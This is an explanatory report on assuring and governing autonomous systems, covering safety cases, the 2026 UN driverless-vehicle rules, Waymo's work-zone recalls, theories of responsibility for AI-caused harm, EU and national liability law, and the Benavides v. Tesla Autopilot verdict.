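News reports are a poor substitute for mandatory incident reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a database of media-reported incidents with the reports that self-driving companies must file in California. The mandatory reports showed five abrupt changes in the pattern of incidents, but only two of them appeared in the media data.

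An appliance maker could collect better evidence than either. With a million connected ovens in use, it would accumulate a million oven-years every year. If no oven caught fire in a year, the zero-failure rule would put the rate below 3 fires per million oven-years. The maker would need three years without a fire to support the earlier illustrative figure of one per million, provided the software and the ovens stayed much the same. It would also have to learn of every fire, which is difficult because a burnt oven stops sending data and its owner may tell only the insurer.

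## Making the safety case and keeping it true after release

An oven maker that can't count every fire still has to decide whether its ovens are safe enough to sell. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that other people can check it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Suppose the driverless taxi gives way to a cyclist in 3,000 staged encounters. That result is evidence for the claim that the taxi will give way to cyclists in the city. The developer also needs an argument that the staged cyclists are a fair sample of the real ones.

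### A case for changing lanes

In an example safety case for the taxi's lane-change recommender, the top claim is that, within its operating domain, the taxi changes lanes at least as safely as a competent and careful driver.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main ways a lane change can hurt someone | Hazard analysis, crash reports, and fewer new hazards each month in road tests | Next year's roads will resemble this year's | New hazards may be rare only because the test cars keep using the same streets |
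| The recommender seldom proposes an unsafe path | Staged cut-ins and closed-loop simulation | The staged cases are as varied as real traffic | The simulated car may brake better than the real one |
| The checker rejects unsafe paths | A proof of the gap rule, and measured braking distances | The sensors have detected everyone nearby | Low sun can hide a cyclist from the recommender and the checker at once |
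| The taxi can abandon a lane change halfway | Track tests with a fault at each stage | The original lane is still free | The car behind may have closed the gap |
| A passenger's words can't cause an unsafe lane change | Tests with safe and dangerous instructions | The testers labelled each instruction correctly for its scene | The same words can become dangerous a second later |
| The developer will notice if a claim stops being true | Monitoring drills and audits of the logs | The cars record their near misses | A car can't log a cyclist it never detected |

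Safety engineers call such a counter-argument a defeater. The developer has to answer it with more evidence, change the design or narrow the claim.

The safety case also has to combine the failure rates of the recommender and the checker. Suppose the recommender proposes an unsafe path in 1 of 10,000 lane changes, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those (illustrative figures). If the failures are independent, the taxi makes one unsafe lane change in 10 million. By the zero-failure rule, the developer needs 30,000 lane changes without an unsafe proposal to support the recommender's rate. To support the checker's rate, the developer needs 3,000 unsafe proposals, all of them caught, and the recommender would take about 30 million lane changes to produce that many. The developer therefore has to create unsafe proposals on purpose, and then argue that they resemble the recommender's own mistakes.

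The sub-claim about passengers matters for cars that take spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable arguments for it, called patterns, with blanks for the details of a particular car. One is for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for showing that it accepts safe ones. The team worked through nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For a lane change, a developer might claim that the taxi refuses "move left now" when a cyclist is alongside but obeys when the lane is clear.

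Ordinary hazard analysis would produce only the claim about refusing dangerous instructions, because it lists only dangerous events. Yu and colleagues added a list of safe events and their expected outcomes, so a car that refused everything would fail. They applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that runs in a simulator. Their paper shows how to organise the argument, but it doesn't report how often SimLingo obeys dangerous instructions, and its top claim covers only the simulator.

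### What UL 4600 and AMLAS require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and supporting infrastructure. It lists many topics and common mistakes, most of which the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. The developer must also choose measurements to check whether each important claim still holds in use, and have an independent assessor examine the case.

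AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the learned component. In its six stages, the developer defines the component's role in the vehicle's safety, turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, collects data, trains the model, verifies it on separate data, and tests it again once it is part of the vehicle. Each stage produces evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. For the lane-change recommender, a requirement to leave a cyclist 8.4 metres of space would lead to a requirement for training data with cyclists at many distances and speeds, in all the lighting conditions the taxi may encounter. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly works from requirements for the vehicle to requirements for the data.

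A taxi company could use AMLAS to build the part of its UL 4600 safety case that covers the recommender. Neither AMLAS nor UL 4600 specifies how much risk is acceptable.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

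For the taxi, an audit of safety management might check who has the authority to stop lane changes across the fleet at midnight on a Sunday. The safety case would be the argument that the lane changes are safe. The rules cover both because a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous car, and even a safe car can become dangerous if the company ignores its incident reports.

The rules take two legal forms. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty, under which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries accept the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China, which have not joined the 1958 treaty. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must start the process of adopting it into national law, but it doesn't have to accept another country's approvals.

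Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the United Nations started its six-month objection period with the notice of 30 July 2026. UN News expected the new framework to take effect in about a month, which is too early for this regulation. A country may also accept the regulation without applying it from the date it takes effect. In the United States, the federal regulator is working on voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulator is taking public comments until 31 July 2027 on topics that include safety cases and work zones.

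A British paper for the UN group's October 2026 meeting identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no method of assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Authorities in different countries may reach different verdicts if they have to devise their own tests, even though they are supposed to accept each other's approvals.

### When one model does the whole drive

At the same meeting, Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to choosing an action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which lowers costs, but outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision. Engineers may also struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

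An end-to-end model gives engineers fewer parts to test separately when they gather evidence for a safety case. If a self-driving taxi has separate software for perception and planning, they can test whether it detected a cyclist and whether it then chose a safe path. With an end-to-end model, they may see only the resulting movement, so the developer would have to rely more on tests of the whole car and on a checker with its own sensors.

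Japan suggested that the group identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need special rules before considering amendments. It proposed no requirements at this stage. A successor group, due to meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. These must be technology-neutral, so a rule aimed only at end-to-end models would be awkward. A requirement that any manufacturer be able to reproduce and explain a crash would be neutral in its wording, but much harder to meet for cars that use end-to-end models.

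### Warning signs and thresholds

Crashes are a lagging indicator because they are counted only after harm has happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses or following too closely, may reveal a problem earlier. The European Commission tested some leading indicators on human driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3 percent, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83.2 percent.

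Those scores are promising, but a developer can't simply copy the limits, because an automated car that reacts faster than a person may be safe at a distance that would be risky for a human driver. The developer also has to show that reducing the indicator reduces crashes. A car that keeps a large gap from other road users could score well and still drive into a closed lane.

Each indicator needs a threshold for action. Suppose the safety case assumes that the taxi forces the vehicle behind to brake hard in at most 1 of 10,000 lane changes, and the fleet makes 200,000 lane changes a week. If that assumption holds, the fleet should average at most 20 such events a week, and would have 32 or more by chance in fewer than 1 week in 100. A reasonable trigger for an investigation is therefore 32 events in a week. For an event as dangerous as driving into a work zone, a single occurrence should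 trigger an investigation.

### Releasing an update in stages

Developers often give new software to a small part of the fleet and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people a bad update can hurt, but it also limits what the developer can learn. If 5 percent of the taxis have the update, they make 10,000 lane changes a week and should cause about one hard-braking event. Suppose the update triples that rate. By the same 1-in-100 standard, the trigger would be 5 events in a week, and the updated taxis would have only an 18 percent chance of reaching it, so one week below the trigger is a poor reason to update the whole fleet. Over four weeks, the trigger would be 10 events, and the chance of reaching it would be 76 percent.

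If an alarm sounds, the developer can roll back the cars to the previous software version. To do this, the developer must have kept that version, the evidence for it and any maps it depends on. Rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same fault, or a worse one that the update removed. In that case the developer can narrow the operating domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on the software.

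### Which updates reopen the case

Every update changes something that the safety case describes, but it needn't reopen every claim. For the taxi, the division might look like this.

| Update | What the developer has to re-examine |
|---|---|
| New music player on a separate computer | Evidence that the computers are separate |
| Retrained recommender | Its proposals, its response to instructions, and how it behaves when the checker corrects it |
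| Smaller minimum gap in the checker | The gap proof, its braking assumptions and the fallback |
| New camera | Perception, and every claim that relies on it |
| Permission to use freeways | The whole case, starting with the list of hazards |

Retraining is the hardest kind of change to contain, because it can alter behaviour the developer meant to leave alone. A model retrained to give cyclists more room might also handle traffic cones differently, so the developer has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones.

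Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can change without notice. If the connected oven uses such a model, its maker should insist on a fixed version or make sure that the temperature checker and thermal cut-out are enough to keep the oven safe whatever the model recommends.

UN negotiators still have to work on system updates and their thresholds. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would govern how manufacturers handle data, testing and changes to their models. Regulators would examine this process instead of approving every model update again. That would let a company fix a dangerous fault quickly, but it relies heavily on the company's own judgement of whether the fix has worked.

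### Waymo's closed freeways

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how difficult that judgement can be. The table draws on Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and, for the November filings, Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

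| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
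| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Its cars begin returning to freeways |
| 29 June | All the driverless cars have the new software |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
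| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls, each apparently covering the same 4,488 vehicles |

The version of the June recall that NHTSA received on 17 June only promised a remedy, but by 2 July Waymo could describe it. The new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, slowed the car if it might be in a work zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved its procedures for identifying planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. In a July statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it was returning to freeways throughout its service area, "including areas with construction".

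The June filing describes 13 entries (1 + 5 + 7) and mentions uncounted "other events", so 13 is a minimum. The November filing adds 11 incidents (8 + 3), for a total of at least 24. The Associated Press reports that California counted three cars entering a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. These are probably among the eight in the November filing, because the date falls within the same period, so adding them would count them twice. On 6 November another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and it is unclear whether Waymo counted that incident among the eight.

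Adding the recalls' vehicle totals together would probably count some cars more than once. The June recall covered cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls seem to cover the whole driverless fleet, including sixth-generation cars.

One of Waymo's November recalls concerns closed lanes. By the end of the month, Waymo had no software fix for this other than keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

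### What the recurrence shows about a fix

Waymo's monitoring found the problem quickly, and a safety committee met within a day of the seven entries in May. The decision that the cars were ready to return was weaker. There were 13 known entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The update didn't end the entries, and without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether it made them less frequent.

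The entries also came in groups, with five on one day and seven on another. Because the cars run the same software, if one mishandles a closure's layout, the next is likely to do the same. The number of mishandled closures is therefore more informative than the number of cars. If the fleet met one such closure a month on average (an illustrative rate), it would have a 14 percent chance of going two months without an entry even if nothing had been fixed. The absence of entries in Rivers for August and September was therefore weak evidence that the update had worked.

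A fix needs its own claim and evidence. Replaying the May closures could show that the updated car would have avoided them, but Waymo needed to know that the car would also avoid closures with other arrangements of signs and cones. The filing doesn't describe the tests behind the decision to return. It also attributes the cars' entries into the closures to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the work zone. These faults would need different fixes and separate tests.

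Waymo's recall over school buses is a similar case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the software fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo had installed the fix.

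California has in effect reopened one part of Waymo's safety case. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the state stressed that the November incidents came after May's restrictions and corrections. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo's low overall injury rate can't meet that condition because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The ban also covers driverless testing, so the evidence will have to come from simulation, staged closures or driving elsewhere.

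### Can a company judge its own case?

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The method that Yu and colleagues propose illustrates this risk because it searches the system's documents for evidence supporting each lowest-level claim in the argument, but not for evidence against it.

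The best-known warning about flawed safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft to a fire in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser had approved the work without examining it properly, so requiring independent approval is not enough.

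Defenders reply that a written case at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. If Waymo had to state why it believed its cars would avoid unfamiliar closures, an assessor could dispute that reason before the cars returned to the freeway. UL 4600 requires independent assessment, and the UN rules require audits. Lee and colleagues want government bodies or accredited third parties to check that the evidence is authentic and complete. They also want a registry to keep each approved version so that others can trace changes.

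These are good replies if the assessor can see the unfavourable evidence. But a supplier may withhold information about its software. British officials raised this problem when the UN group discussed approving driving systems separately from the cars they go into. An auditor checking procedures might also find every document in order and not discover that the car misreads cones. The assessor needs access to failed tests and incident logs, and some freedom to choose new tests.

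An assessor could set up lane closures on a test track without showing them to the developer's engineers beforehand. If the car avoided the closed lane in each of 50 varied layouts, the zero-failure rule would support a claim that its failure rate is below 6 percent for closures of that kind.

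## Who is responsible when a recommended action causes harm

Even a sound safety case leaves some risk, so a machine that passed every assessment can still injure someone. Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to bring a pan of boiling water to the table. The recommender, a model from another company, proposes carrying the pan across the kitchen at normal speed. The robot's checker accepts the proposal and a remote supervisor approves it. A visitor then steps in front of the robot. It stops in time, but so sharply that the water spills and scalds the visitor.

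Five parties could have changed what happened.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out | How it could have prevented the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and the model's updates | How the model moves full containers | Train on full containers, or warn the robot maker that the model ignores liquids |
| Robot maker | The sensors, the checker and how the robot stops | That owners would ask for soup and hot drinks | Detect a full pan and move slowly, or refuse to carry it |
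| Installer | The map and speed limits for this home | That the route crosses a busy doorway | Set a lower speed there |
| Owner | The request | That the water was boiling and a visitor was nearby | Carry the pan, or keep the visitor away |
| Supervisor | Approval of the plan | Whatever the screen showed | Reject the plan |

In this case, the robot maker bears the most responsibility. It could foresee that the robot would carry hot liquids, it chose the sharp stop, and it had months to test the two together, while the supervisor had only a few seconds. If the developer had hidden failed tests with full pans, much of the responsibility would pass to the developer. If the robot had refused to carry boiling water and the owner had then told it the water was cold, most of the responsibility would pass to the owner.

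### Records that settle the facts

Witnesses can say that the robot stopped and the water spilled, but most of the table depends on events inside software.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the owner ask for? | The spoken or written instruction |
| What did the model propose, and from what information? | The proposal, the camera images and the model's version |
| Did the checker test for a full pan? | The checker's decision and the limits it applied |
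| Could the robot have detected the water? | Readings from the force sensor in its wrist |
| What did the supervisor see, and for how long? | A copy of the screen, with times |
| Who had last changed the speed limits? | The history of settings and updates |

UN rules require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving, which logs who or what was in control, but no general rule seems to require such records for household robots and ovens. For example, under UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, the log shows when the lane-keeping system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or developed a serious fault, and when the driver overrode it. A separate event data recorder keeps the speed, braking and accelerator position for the last few seconds before a crash.

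German law requires a car that can drive itself to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The law also limits how long the data are kept, normally to six months, or to three years after an accident.

These records can show who was driving, but not why the software chose a path or why a checker approved it. They may also end too soon. A British paper on mitigated risk conditions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the question of what a vehicle must record after it reaches such a condition. It also gives three options for driverless features that have left their operating domain. What happens after a vehicle stops matters because Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian after it had stopped once.

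### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Suppose the records are complete and show that everyone behaved sensibly. The developer tested full pans, the maker fitted a sensor, and the model still did something that nobody expected. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that in such cases nobody may be responsible at all. His argument has roughly five steps:

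1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently because of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The maker can predict what the machine will do, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over responsibility from the maker.
3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a new situation.
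4. For some of the harm such a machine causes, therefore, nobody meets the condition in step 1.
5. Society won't give up these machines, so it must either blame people who had no control or accept that nobody is to blame.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. The robot's maker can't predict this spill in this kitchen, but it can predict that robots carrying hot water will sometimes spill it, and it can estimate how often by testing. Someone who throws a brick off a bridge can't predict which car it will hit, but is still responsible. Matthias's argument requires the stronger claim that makers can't foresee even the general kind of harm. That is plausible for very strange behaviour but not for spilled water. His argument also fits machines that keep learning after sale better than those whose networks stay fixed between updates, because a maker can test a fixed network before releasing it.

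One reply is that several people can share responsibility even if none of them had full control, because each of the five parties controlled something and can answer for that part. But Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that when many people contribute to a computer system, each can blame the others and nobody answers for the harm. In practice, sharing responsibility works only if someone has written down in advance who was meant to do what, as a safety case should.

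Another reply is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for what a military robot does. A robot maker could similarly promise to pay for every scald its robots cause. That promise would settle who pays and give the maker a reason to prevent spills, but it wouldn't make the maker guilty, since agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable event is different from deserving it.

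A third group of philosophers trace responsibility back to earlier decisions. Drunk drivers, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and then drive. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) apply this idea to autonomous systems, arguing that at least one person involved in the design or use of a system should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. If the robot maker released a model without testing it on full pans, responsibility for the spill traces back to that decision.

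Tracing harm back to the decisions behind it closes most of the responsibility gap, because developers make many such decisions and safety assurance is meant to expose them. It can't close the whole gap, because there is no bad decision to find if the developer and the maker took every reasonable precaution. Blaming nobody may then be correct, but the visitor still has burns and medical bills, so the law needs a way to decide who pays when no one is at fault.

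### Blame on the nearest person

Matthias worried that nobody would be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

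Elish's main examples predate modern AI. Early accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stressed the operators' mistakes. But a valve had stuck open, and a light on the control panel suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched off over the Atlantic when its speed sensors iced up, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish points out that automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. The Tempe prosecution, in which the operator faced a charge and Uber did not, follows the pattern closely.

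Case studies like these can't establish how often the blame is unfair. Some operators are careless, and Elish doesn't deny it. She argues that the last person to touch the controls is easier to find and understand than a design decision made three years earlier. In the kitchen, the supervisor's name is on the approval. But if the screen showed a pan without showing whether it was full, and the company expected an answer within five seconds, the approval is better evidence that the supervisor was present than that they had control.

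### Fault, defects and strict liability

The visitor can seek compensation on three different legal grounds, which ask different questions about the same spill.

Negligence asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, times its size, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

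*B* < *PL*

Suppose a sensor that detects full pans costs €8 per robot, and without it one robot in 5,000 will cause a scald worth €100,000 in its lifetime (illustrative figures). The expected loss per robot, *PL*, is then €20, which is more than the sensor costs, so the maker was negligent to omit it. If only one robot in 50,000 would cause such a scald, *PL* is €2, the omission was reasonable, and the visitor receives no compensation.

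Product liability depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Florida's courts, for example, use two tests. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers often call this strict liability because the maker's care is no defence, but the visitor still has to prove a defect. The risk-utility test works much like Hand's comparison. The consumer-expectation test may favour the visitor even when the sensor isn't worth its cost, because people may reasonably expect a household robot not to scald guests.

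Liability for operating a dangerous thing is stricter still, since the victim only has to prove that the thing caused the injury. Many countries apply this rule to motor vehicles, but few if any apply it to household robots. Under this rule, the victim would receive compensation in every version of the example, whatever the sensor costs.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, so an oven first sold before then stays under the older rules. People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and loss of personal data, but not for the defective product itself.

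The most important change for AI is that software counts as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introduction states that developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider factors including the product's foreseeable use, the other products it connects to, and any ability to keep learning after sale.

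Under the 1985 law, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for software and updates within the maker's control, and for a failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an update in 2029 makes the robot stop more sharply, its maker can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe in 2027. But releasing a better version later doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

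A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court makes certain presumptions that help the claimant do so.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
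| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

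The last row could matter most for neural networks, because even their engineers may be unable to explain why a network acted as it did. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including the period when it still controlled the product. That defence resembles Matthias's gap, and courts will have to decide whether "nobody could have predicted this output" is enough. It probably shouldn't be if a known test method would have found the fault.

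A directive works through national laws, and many of those are late. When the law firm Reed Smith counted in summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, while twelve other countries, including Germany, had drafts. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a 1987 Act that fits pure software poorly. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

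### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Product liability also applies to cars, but proving a defect can take years, and traffic law is often faster. The car industry's levels of automation help explain the differences. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, also called conditional automation, the car drives itself in some conditions and the person must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating domain.

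In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victims when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with regulation and criminal law. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though not for failing to take over after a proper request. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive without supervision. As of 2025, the government aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

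Under German law, liability falls first on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it and usually owns it. The keeper is liable for injuries from the vehicle's operation even when not at fault, and compulsory insurance pays. When an automated function causes the harm, the keeper's maximum liability for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million. A driver using a Level 3 system may look away but must stay ready to take over, and can avoid personal liability by showing that they weren't at fault. Laws of 2017 and 2021 already allow Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). A driverless taxi service also needs approval for the vehicle and the area, registration and a passenger-transport licence, and most German projects are still pilots.

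A draft Chinese traffic law would make the carmaker responsible for crashes and violations that occur while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). A local regulation that Shenzhen adopted in 2022 instead holds the driver liable first, or the owner if there is no driver, and lets them seek compensation from the maker afterwards.

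| Law | Who pays or answers first | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of a defective product or component | Covers products first marketed from 9 December; many national laws late |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The car's insurer | In force, for vehicles officially classed as automated |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The company behind the authorised system | Passed, with full effect planned for late 2027 |
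| German road traffic law | The keeper, through insurance | In force |
| China's draft traffic law | The carmaker, while Level 3 is active | Draft |

The German rule is the simplest for a victim because it applies whether a person or the software was driving. The British immunity and the Chinese draft apply only when the car is driving itself, so neither would protect a driver using Level 2 assistance, the kind of system at issue in the most important verdict so far.

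### Benavides v. Tesla

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S to Key Largo with Autopilot on. On Card Sound Road, a dark two-lane road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator, which suspended that limit and raised the speed to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

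The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Tesla argues that its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped. The parties also disagree about which functions were still working once McGee pressed the pedal.

McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving and admitted he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts itself off because the driver isn't paying attention. He often cleared them by putting the car into park and back into drive. On the last trip he had received one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems recorded this misuse,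 but the company did not meaningfully restrict his use of Autopilot.

The plaintiffs said that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, watched the driver more closely, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its comparable system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use such systems. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that disabling Autopilot wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla was still a cause because the design had made him complacent. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom left the question to a jury, because an injury can have several legal causes if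 each contributed substantially.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* compares the case with an earlier trial that Tesla won, in which the injured party was a driver who had been drinking. The victims in this case were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

The evidence included a recording that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it didn't have. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered that copy from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied hiding anything. The judge didn't find enough evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to pay for the recovery.

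The recovered data supported both sides. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away, which left 1.9 seconds at 62 mph (28 m/s). If the car had braked at once at 8 m/s², it could have stopped in 48 metres. If it had only sounded an alarm, and McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 55 mph, so an alarm at that point would have achieved little (the braking and reaction figures are illustrative). The stronger case against Tesla is that, in the minutes and months before the crash, it let an inattentive driver keep using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road.

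In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports the full damages, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports Tesla's shares of them.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
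| Total | – | about $243 million |

McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded.

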